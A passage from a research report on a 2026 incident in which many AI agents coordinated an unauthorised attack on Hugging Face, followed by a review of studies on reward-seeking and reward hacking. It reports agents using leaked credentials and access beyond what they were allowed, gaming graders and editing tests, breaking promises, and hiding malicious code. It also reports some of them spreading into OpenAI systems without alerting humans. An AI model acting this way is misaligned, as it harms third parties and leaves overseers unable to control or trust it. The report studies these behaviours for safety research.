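Another volunteer, which called itself EARLY, still had a very large budget. It hesitated because submitting early would end its chance of success, but other agents urged it to go ahead. EARLY believed it was poisoned and finally reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators found this case late and could not determine how the experiment turned out.

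Some people on social media drew on EARLY's reasoning to object that if the agents thought they were going to fail anyway, they gave up nothing by helping. Patel replied in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, pointing to an agent that plainly felt it had something to lose. It had promised to disable its target because "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it was poisoned and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to honour the promise.

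Patel is right that this agent saw it had something to lose. But it also reasoned that its earlier exposure to the flag had lowered the value of its run, so it already considered what it was giving up damaged. It also may not have gone through with the experiment. The agent that was planning for its own success is a better example of helping at real risk to itself, because it did not treat its run as lost. But its risk was smaller, since it faced only a possible malfunction during grading, whereas disabling the target would almost certainly have made the first agent fail.

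Agents also declined to run experiments on the grader. The agent that first proposed them set up an ambitious one, then removed it minutes before submitting. It was more than 90% confident that the flag it already had would work, so it thought the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases. It estimated the risk to its own submission at more than 10%, then revised that to perhaps more than 20%. In the interview, Cotra said that the agents' altruism was "not absolute", meaning that they would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others but not for a small one.

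This pattern suggests that the agents gave some weight to both their own success and that of other agents. Obedience may partly explain it. Among 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work traced back to a single coordinator, and some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had also trained the main model to collaborate. But obedience does not explain why some agents shared discoveries without being asked, or why one withdrew its own experiment.

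Agents helped one another more than the table shows. The 21 agents tagged for helping are only those that joined the attack to help, and agents also helped one another on the board in many other ways.

### What the agents knew about the rules

Many of the agents knew at the time that they were going beyond their task. OpenAI later called their actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had Sol check samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. Agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and the investigators saw no case of an agent concluding that the attack was a legitimate part of the test. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing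 it.

Misgivings occasionally changed what an agent did. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It left the machines alone on ethical grounds but continued to use other access it should not have had.

A third agent wanted to send a researcher a polite email asking for permission to use a restricted dataset, and it asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The same agent had apparently found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use. Its behavior doesn't seem consistent, since asking permission was by far the more acceptable way to get the data. The agents seem to have objected to particular kinds of action but not to the attack as a whole.

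The agents almost never considered alerting a human. A search of all the transcripts for cases where they did produced ten results, of which only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents followed through. According to an analysis agent, some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. In some cases they raised the problem on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Cotra points out that by then the agents had full internet access and could have sent an email.

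The transcripts give little support for the idea that the agents kept silent to hide from people. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about avoiding human attention. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its records, the reason was to fool the grader. The agents also showed no interest in disguising their reasoning traces, which described the cheating openly, though an agent that feared a human investigation would have disguised those first.

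There were a few exceptions, such as the malicious code with the harmless description, which was meant to get past people at Hugging Face. The search for deception relied on Sol, so it may have missed others. Cotra does not find the agents' general lack of interest in humans very reassuring. The agents got their idea of the grader from a paper, and Cotra thinks that if they had read there that people would check for cheating, they would probably have put as much effort into deceiving people. On this view, the agents had no particular attitude to human oversight and deceived whatever they thought could stop them from passing.

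The attack ended before the agents had finished their plan, so most of them probably never submitted an answer. Their submissions would have been a direct test of what they wanted the information for. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven of the agents that Sol had identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. The investigators do not know why, though they suspect that some outside process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

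Other agents carried on after that date. By 19 July, some had gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different, unreleased model and had found material left behind by the earlier agents. OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not examine why the later agents kept going, or whether their actions were still aimed at the test.

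## Does training produce agents that seek reward?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days to satisfy a grader whose verdict could not change them. One explanation is that earlier training had trained them to seek high scores. This could happen because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced high-scoring attempts. An agent that aims for a high score will look for whatever scores well on any task, from repairing a program to answering a chemistry question, so training strengthens that aim on every task. It strengthens a narrower skill, such as fixing Python code, only on tasks where the skill helps. Over long and varied training, the aim should therefore grow stronger relative to narrower skills.

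The weak point is that other tendencies can score just as well, and training has no direct view of which one is at work.

### Selection in numbers

An invented example shows how fast the aim of scoring well could spread, and where selection stops being informative. Suppose that 80% of an agent's training tasks are solvable and 20% are impossible, and that two patterns of thought each guide half of its attempts. Under pattern A, the agent works honestly, solves every solvable task and scores 0.8 on average. Under pattern B, it does whatever raises its score, so it solves the same tasks but also cheats successfully on half of the impossible ones, and scores 0.9 on average.

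If each pattern's share grows in proportion to its score, every round of training multiplies the ratio of B to A by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. After 10 rounds the ratio is about 3.2 to 1 and B governs 76% of attempts. After 30 rounds it is about 34 to 1 and B governs 97%.

A third pattern, C, is "never give up". Under C the agent gives no thought to scores, but it refuses to leave a task unfinished. It cheats exactly as often as under B and also scores 0.9. If the three patterns start with equal shares, after 30 rounds A is down to about 1%, and B and C have about 49% each. Training doesn't change the ratio of C to B, so if C had started out nine times as common as B, it would still be nine times as common at the end. An agent that cheats a great deal after training may therefore be seeking reward, or it may just be unwilling to give up.

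Even with a better grader, honest work and score-seeking could earn the same score. Suppose the grader gave full marks for reporting that an impossible task is impossible. Under A the agent makes the report and scores 1.0. Under B it does the same, because the report now scores best. Under C it keeps trying to finish and stays at 0.9, so training selects against its stubbornness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader earns as much reward as an agent that does what its developers intend, so training does not penalise it.

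### Turner's objection

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 that people had misunderstood reward, which changes an agent but need not make the agent want it. For example, when a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it has been attending to rubbish and bins. Training therefore strengthens its ways of spotting rubbish and picking it up, and cannot strengthen thoughts about reward that it never had.

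Turner also thought the argument from selection would apply equally well to goals other than reward. If reward always comes with a clean floor, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for wanting clean floors. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want food, company and many other things more than they want as many descendants as possible. A robot that cared about clean floors might even avoid seizing control of its own reward, since doing so could make it stop caring about floors.

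According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. Some systems, for example, predict how much reward each possible action will bring and choose accordingly. Turner was writing about methods that directly adjust a network's tendencies after each attempt, which is how developers commonly train language models. Gwern's reply therefore gives less reason to think that the agents discussed here seek reward.

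Language models raise a more serious difficulty for Turner. The robot starts out with no notion of reward, but a language model has learned about graders, test suites and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. From its first task, it can reason about what the tests will check, and if that reasoning helps, training will strengthen it. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce an agent that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task. Turner also distinguishes wanting reward from finding an unintended solution. An agent that edits a test has found an unintended solution, but it may not want reward.

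A rare thought could come to dominate if its gains carry over between kinds of task. To extend the invented example, suppose pattern B governs only one attempt in 1,000 at the start, and its advantage lasts ten rounds, until honest methods catch up. On a single kind of task, B's share rises to about 3 in 1,000 and stops there. If the agent instead trains on six kinds of task at once, and B's gains on each carry over fully to the others, B gets the equivalent of sixty rounds of growth and reaches 54%. If B starts at one in a million, twelve kinds of task are enough for it to dominate.

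Varied training can thus let B grow even from a very small start. This result depends heavily on the assumption that thinking about the grader transfers between tasks and honest skill does not. But honest skills such as careful debugging are also useful on many kinds of task. If they transfer as easily, honest methods catch up sooner and B may never grow.

### The behavioural selection model

Redwood Research's behavioural selection model is a more general version of the argument. It uses a causal graph, a diagram of what leads to what, to work out which patterns of thought would gain the most influence over what the agent does once people are using it. The graph traces the path from an action during training to that later influence.

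For a coding agent, the graph might run as follows. The agent writes code, the code passes its tests, and the grader gives a high score. Training then strengthens the patterns behind the attempt, and those patterns shape the version of the agent that the company deploys. That influence has further consequences, such as access to more computers. An agent can be motivated to reach any step in this chain, and three families of motivation can fit training about equally well.

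Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something that leads directly to selection, such as a high score. Schemers aim at something that comes after selection, and they seek high scores to gain influence that serves a further goal. The remaining family consists of mixtures of narrower drives, which Redwood calls kludges. Such an agent might like passing tests, dislike unfinished work and want to please the user, and together these drives might earn the same scores. "Never give up" would be one drive in such a mixture.

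All three families can score equally well, so which one training produces must depend on something other than the score. Redwood gives some weight to simplicity. A single goal that applies in every situation gets more practice than a drive that applies in only a few. Schemers also have a simple goal, but they need an extra step of reasoning to get from that goal to the score, and a step that training never requires may disappear. This is a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers, but a weaker reason to expect them rather than mixtures, because training begins with a language model that already has many narrow drives. The discussion of unidentified goals covers arguments for expecting schemers anyway.

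Redwood treats all of this as uncertain and does not expect agents to seek fitness alone. In a later essay on the risks of fitness-seeking, it suggests that much of the danger comes from agents that seek fitness only in part and are otherwise benign. On that view, the useful question is how much weight a given agent gives its score, and in what circumstances.

### Reward, approval and selection

"Reward-seeking" covers several aims that usually lead to the same behavior. Suppose a coding agent discovers a fault that lets it overwrite the number that training uses as its reward. An agent that wants reward in the strict sense will use the fault even if its code fails and the log still shows a low score. An agent that wants the grader to approve of its code has no reason to use it. An agent that wants to be selected will leave the fault alone and accept a lower reward if the developers are likely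 to notice and discard the agent. Redwood calls this last kind an influence-seeker.

Redwood proposes "honest tests" to tell some of these apart. Developers would truthfully offer an agent control over its own training on an isolated computer and watch whether it set its reward to the maximum. A strict reward-seeker should accept even if it expects the developers never to release it afterwards, because it cares only about the present reward, whereas an influence-seeker should decline. But an agent has little reason to believe the offer. A reward-seeker that suspects a trick may decline too, and if developers train agents on such tests, the agents may learn to distrust these offers.

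Reward-seekers can also differ in how much of their own activity they care about. In basic reinforcement learning, training strengthens each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode. In that case, an agent that cares only about the return on its present action behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. The two can behave differently when rewards arrive at several points, or when training doesn't treat all actions in an episode the same way.

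An episode can also include several agents whose work is scored together, which gives a reward-seeker a reason to help the others. If the Hugging Face agents did not share a score, the ones that put their own runs at risk are evidence against pure reward-seeking and one reason to consider explanations based on roles and habits.

### Do agents think about their graders?

The reasoning trace is the most direct place to look for reward-seeking. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines versions of o3 that the company saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. For a model, it means reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario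 it was given.

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During this training, the share of attempts at these tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, though OpenAI had not trained it on tests of that kind. On tests of engineering ability, that share stayed at zero, but the wider category of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In one scenario, which tempts the model to falsify records of excessive readings, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed roughly constant. The model also began to search its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there.

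This fits the argument from selection, but successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this stretch of training, so rewards for cheating can hardly be the main reason o3 came to think about graders. Perhaps the habit earned reward by improving honest work. For example, a model that considers what hidden tests might check is more likely to write code that handles an empty file. If so, training can produce a lot of thought about graders without rewarding much dishonesty, and such thought is weaker evidence of a wish to cheat than it first appears.

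Later safety training had uneven effects. In the record-keeping scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not yet know whether the large drop in metagaming means the model stopped thinking about oversight or stopped writing such thoughts down.

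*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay, doubts that the published transcripts show metagaming at all. It singles out one in which o3 answers a question from a test of what models know about themselves. OpenAI's example from that test asks whether the question is part of a process by which developers oversee the model, which is hard to answer without thinking about oversight. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for that transcript, but much less so for the falsified records, where nothing in the task requires the model to speculate about how someone will score its reply.

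*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler experiment, in which researchers told the model what number to output but hinted that an odd number would earn reward instead. A late version of o3, again from before safety training, followed the hint more often than either an early version or the o3 that OpenAI released. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The model still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that people would review its reasoning whenever it did. In some of the runs with that warning, the model decided the warning was a bluff.

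In the discussion beneath the results, one participant thought that only an agent interested in the present episode would cheat so openly, because an influence-seeker or a schemer would hide it. Someone involved in the research replied, "we can't tell what it is". The model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the testers wanted it to be cunning. It had also had no safety training yet, so it had little reason to think that cheating openly would have bad consequences for it. An honest test would be the natural next step, but almost any question about reward led the model to speculate for pages about what the testers wanted it to think.

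### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to get around the ambiguity of reasoning traces. On tests built to bring out reward-seeking, o3 mentioned its grader in about 30% of transcripts but acted on the grader's presumed wishes in about 40%, so a trace can leave out the motive. The researchers changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

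The researchers trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that treated the belief as an established fact. The documents described what graders and people prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model would have no behaviour to copy. Stating the belief in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it, or may recognise a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did when the researchers contrasted a grader's wishes with a user's.

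In one set of documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred its opposite. In another, the preferences were reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how often the two copies used a given style. The preferences had to conflict because, when early versions of the documents described only one party's preference, the models inferred that everyone else shared it, and the researchers could not tell whose wishes the models were following. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had no independent reason to prefer one.

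To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified whom the model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the user-pleasing model, which appeared on average to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, because the unmodified version already leaned towards graders. That is plausible, but the method still did not fully pass the check.

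They then applied it to four versions of o3 from the same run of reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences influenced o3 more as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or (as a control) an invented European law. When neither party was the grader, the balance changed comparatively little, so training had made o3 more responsive to graders in particular. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

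The most striking result is about honesty. In one task, the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
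| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version chose what the grader rewarded in both conditions, which made it more honest in the second. The 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In one run under the first condition, the model wrote in its reasoning that leadership treats broken promises as failures, then wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and broke its promise. The gap between the conditions was also much larger for the late version in the scenario about falsified records.

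These results are hard to explain by stubbornness alone, because an agent that never gives up, or one with a fixed habit of cheating, should break its promise at about the same rate whatever its grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing tests. This training raised the average effect of the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The documents concerned coding style and never mentioned test-editing, so the cheating had generalised into a broader tendency to follow graders' preferences, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

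The evidence is limited to short programming tasks and a single run of reinforcement learning, on versions of o3 that the public never used. Training on the documents may also have altered the models in ways that nobody checked for. The method measures only whether an agent follows its grader, not why. A schemer that wanted good scores for some further purpose would look the same. So would an agent that wanted to help but had come to believe that whatever earns reward is what people really want, a possibility that Redwood also lists.

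Evidence from the internal activity of Anthropic's models supports the same conclusion. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

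### How often agents cheat

Many people think the best evidence of reward-seeking is how often agents cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the numbers from METR's 2025 experiment on whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating at one programming task.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
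|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each version was run 20 times, so the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs and may well be due to chance. The table does not show whether o3 was pursuing the score or was compelled to finish the task, since either kind of agent might ignore the instruction.

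Later models cheat on longer and harder work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks, according to the newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) counts runs that appeared to succeed and gives its figure for long tasks as a minimum. Rates can be much higher on individual tests. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, where the agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

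These percentages measure different things. The 16% is a share of successes, and that share rises as tasks get harder even if the agent's willingness to cheat stays the same. In the invented example, pattern B cheats on half of the impossible tasks, and cheating accounts for 0.1 of its 0.9 score, or 11% of its successes. If half of all tasks were impossible, the same agent would succeed on 75% of them, and cheating would account for a third of its successes. The 80% for MirrorCode is a share of attempts, including failed ones. Counting failed attempts can make a large difference. In 2025 METR first looked for cheating among o3's suspiciously high scores on one set of research tasks. It then read every run in the groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

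The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more, as one might expect if reinforcement learning steadily produced reward-seekers. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor found more cheating among more capable models, except GPT models, and that Zhong and colleagues found the same, except among Claude models. He also reports that results from another benchmark showed less cheating among more capable models. These findings are weak evidence for or against reward-seeking, because a more capable agent can solve more tasks honestly and so has less need to cheat. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes contained an explicit rationale, often one that treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. That fits a mixture of narrower drives at least as well as it fits an agent focused on its score.

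METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. When agents cheat, then, their aim seems closely tied to the task and its score. How often they cheat can't show that aim more precisely, and the experiments that changed models' beliefs are much better evidence that some models respond to the score itself.

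### Why care about a test that cannot change you?

Dwarkesh Patel raised a puzzle with Ajeya Cotra on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A reward-seeker should care about reward, but ExploitGym offered none, because its results would not change the network.

Cotra answered that the models companies release are ones whose habits of effort generalise from training to tests and ordinary use. An AI that made an effort only when it believed it was in training would do brilliantly on every training task, then do nothing when it noticed that a customer's task was not training. Neural networks do not seem to learn that way. If one did, the company would find it useless and train again until it had a model that kept trying.

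The argument explains the agents' effort well. Some of the behaviour it predicts has appeared in everyday work, outside benchmarks. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions and found agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work. In nearly 2% of sessions, this behaviour was flagrant or highly consequential. But the argument does little to explain what the agents are trying to achieve. An agent that had learned to "never give up" would apply that to tests as readily as one that had learned to "get a high score", and Cotra's description of models that learn to solve problems and try hard fits either.

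The argument that companies would discard useless models is also limited. It rules out an AI that sits idle outside training, but one that works hard everywhere and cheats only where it suspects a grader would be useful enough to keep.

Redwood suggests another possible answer to the puzzle, which is that some reward-seekers may act as though they are in training however strong the evidence that they are not. In training, such an agent would outscore one that tried less hard whenever it wrongly concluded that its score didn't matter. Redwood adds that training may favor such agents only weakly, since an agent in training may seldom become very confident that it is somewhere else. An influence-seeker would have a more straightforward reason to care about its score, because test results can affect whether a company releases a model. However, Wijk and colleagues' analysis did not record release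 among the agents' reasons for joining the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model that most of those agents ran on.

The puzzle may also assume a distinction the agents do not draw. In the traces that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published, o3 switches between "the evaluation" and "the training environment" within a few lines, and uses "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. An agent that has spent its whole training working out what a grader rewards may treat anything that looks like a grader the same way, whether or not the result will change the agent.

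These explanations lead to different predictions about an agent that firmly believes nobody will score its work. An agent that seeks a grader's approval should lose interest in cheating, while one that cannot leave a task unfinished should keep cheating. An agent that always acts as though it is in training should also keep cheating, but to please a grader it imagines. Højmark and colleagues' method could in principle implant such a belief, but they found that models recalled implanted beliefs less reliably in some of their more complex tasks. Days of work on an impossible problem would be much harder than any setting they tried.

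## Could trained habits, roles and peers explain the activity instead?

An agent that keeps cheating when nobody will score it may be repeating what worked in training, playing a role it has learned, or copying the agents around it. None of these explanations requires the agent to want a high score, although it may have learned the behavior through rewards in training.

### Habits from training

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its models' reasoning and actions in millions of past runs, including training runs of the models involved. Much of what the agents did in July had precedents in those runs, and some of the precedents had earned reward. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could only query from outside. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social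 media site that had no way to set the time. It took control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs for the model that drove the attack.

Training also taught the agents to work together. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among a few helpers through an official communication tool. In rare cases, an agent without the tool would leave a note in shared storage, often as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. Training then reinforced this way of communicating. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The main model had also trained during a period when agents were using an earlier message board in the same software, so looking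 for other agents there in July was already familiar behaviour.

These findings explain where the parts of the attack came from, but a reward-seeker would also have cheated and probed more as training went on. They also don't explain the planning, in which hundreds of agents divided up a project that lasted days. The examples OpenAI gives from training are much smaller, with an agent getting round one obstacle or asking for one file. Even the nearest precedent, in May, involved one agent using somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file.

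The agents also solved problems they had created. Wijk and colleagues describe how, on 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. The models knew about signatures from human text, but habit does not explain how they recognised that signatures would fix a mix-up on an improvised message board. Habit may better explain the behaviour of one agent, which wondered whether to verify a signature and then acted on the message without doing so.

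### Playing a part

Language models learn from human text how different kinds of people behave, and later training favours some of those characters over others. An agent may therefore act on an idea of what sort of agent it is. This differs from a habit because changing that idea can alter behaviour on tasks unrelated to those used in training.

The best evidence comes from MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do things the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code. In another version, where the researchers told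 the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared.

The cheating earned reward in both versions, so reward alone cannot explain why only one of them led to sabotage. The researchers' instruction changed what cheating implied about the model. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes has evidence that it is the kind of agent that defies them, and permission to cheat removes that evidence.

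The Hugging Face agents fit this pattern only partly. They knew they were breaking rules, and some of their training had rewarded unauthorised shortcuts. But they showed little general malice, and some refused particular actions on ethical grounds.

The agents' names for their group may also have given them a role to play. Some called it a "collective" and others a "swarm", which ordinarily means a mass of creatures that moves as one, often destructively, and in which no individual matters much. An agent that thinks of itself as part of a swarm might act like part of one, and each post that used the word could have led new arrivals to think of themselves the same way.

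The agents did act like members of an organisation. Wijk and colleagues found them writing about teams, owners, deadlines and vetoes. Sometimes the procedures worked. When the agent responsible for a shared file went silent, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and then replaced the file. In another case, an agent said it would take a risky step unless somebody objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. A veto period that short serves no purpose, so the agent was probably imitating a procedure it knew from human workplaces.

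The claim about the word "swarm" is much weaker. The word may have come after the behaviour, since it is a reasonable name for a thousand agents working at once. Researchers could test the claim by replacing "swarm" with "colleagues" in otherwise identical messages and counting how many agents still join in.

### The influence of other agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another during a run. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received an impossible programming problem from *ImpossibleBench*, with instructions not to write code that merely produced the answers the tests expected and to report any task it could not complete. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The record marked code as accepted if it passed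 the visible tests, one of which was faulty, and as rejected otherwise.

Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In the first team experiment, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the influence of teammates, because some problems are easier to cheat on, and agents working on those were more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat themselves.

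Vaid avoided this difficulty in later experiments by planting the cheats. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

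Few agents cheated alone, so Luna's 44% with no cheat to copy needs explaining. Vaid traced much of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it. An accepted cheat in the record gives an agent the same information about the grader. A reward-seeker would act on that information, so some of what looks like peer pressure may be reward-seeking by better-informed agents.

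Reward-seeking does not explain why agents copied cheats that had failed. In one experiment, 68% of agents copied a cheat even though the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Some may have assumed that the visible tests would still decide their own result. Vaid also suggests that a cheat shows agents how to pass a faulty test that every correct solution fails. When agents working alone saw a working cheat with no author's name, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.

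Other agents could also discourage cheating. With no labels in the record, a warning from an honest teammate cut cheating from 54 of 84 cases to 18 of 84. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, warnings had much less effect, and 82% of agents still cheated.

The influence did not last long. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The agents seem to have responded to their immediate context without developing a lasting tendency to cheat.

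This fits how the attack on Hugging Face grew. Most of the established agents joined only after one of them had proved that it could read internal files, which showed the others that the method worked and how to use it. But peers explain the spread of the attack better than its beginning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, whereas some agent on the message board had to be the first to look for credentials. Agents can also overreach without peers to copy. Swarmchasers found no sign that the Tencent agents communicated, yet many of them tried to get past the same map service's defences.

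### Drifting away from the goal

An agent might also drift from its goal gradually over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund, one financial quarter at a time. The agents were instructed to pursue a goal, such as keeping the fund's carbon emissions low, but received news articles and investor emails favoring profit. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to the original goal, then return to that goal without a reminder.

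The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent put 80% of its available money into suitable companies when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the goal was profit and the instructions simply stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, but they fell sharply when the instructions called profit the agent's only goal. In the harder version, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its original goal after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

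To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were continuing a pattern in their own past behaviour, not just forgetting a distant instruction. The researchers call this explanation only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

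In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put seven newer models through 30 quarters of the same kind of pressure and found almost no drift. They then had the models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and several carried on in the same direction. In the longest test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. Many of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell what they already held. That looks more like a failure to undo the previous agent's investments than a change of goal.

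Drift explains little about the Hugging Face agents. They pursued a pass for days, and one of their main coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it no longer looked useful for passing. They did abandon the limits on how they were supposed to pass, but many wrote that they knew they were doing so.

Inheritance is a closer parallel. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer treated some of the earlier findings as settled. Agents that arrived later read a board already full of cheating. The parallel is imperfect because Menon and colleagues presented the drifted run as the model's own past, whereas an agent on the board could see that it was reading somebody else's messages. Gradual drift may fit ColonistOne's case better, since its letters to researchers seem to have grown out of notes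 about its own mistakes, but nobody can check this without its logs.

### Why would an agent give up its own score?

A reward-seeker should not ruin its own run for the benefit of others, yet several of the Hugging Face agents agreed to do so.

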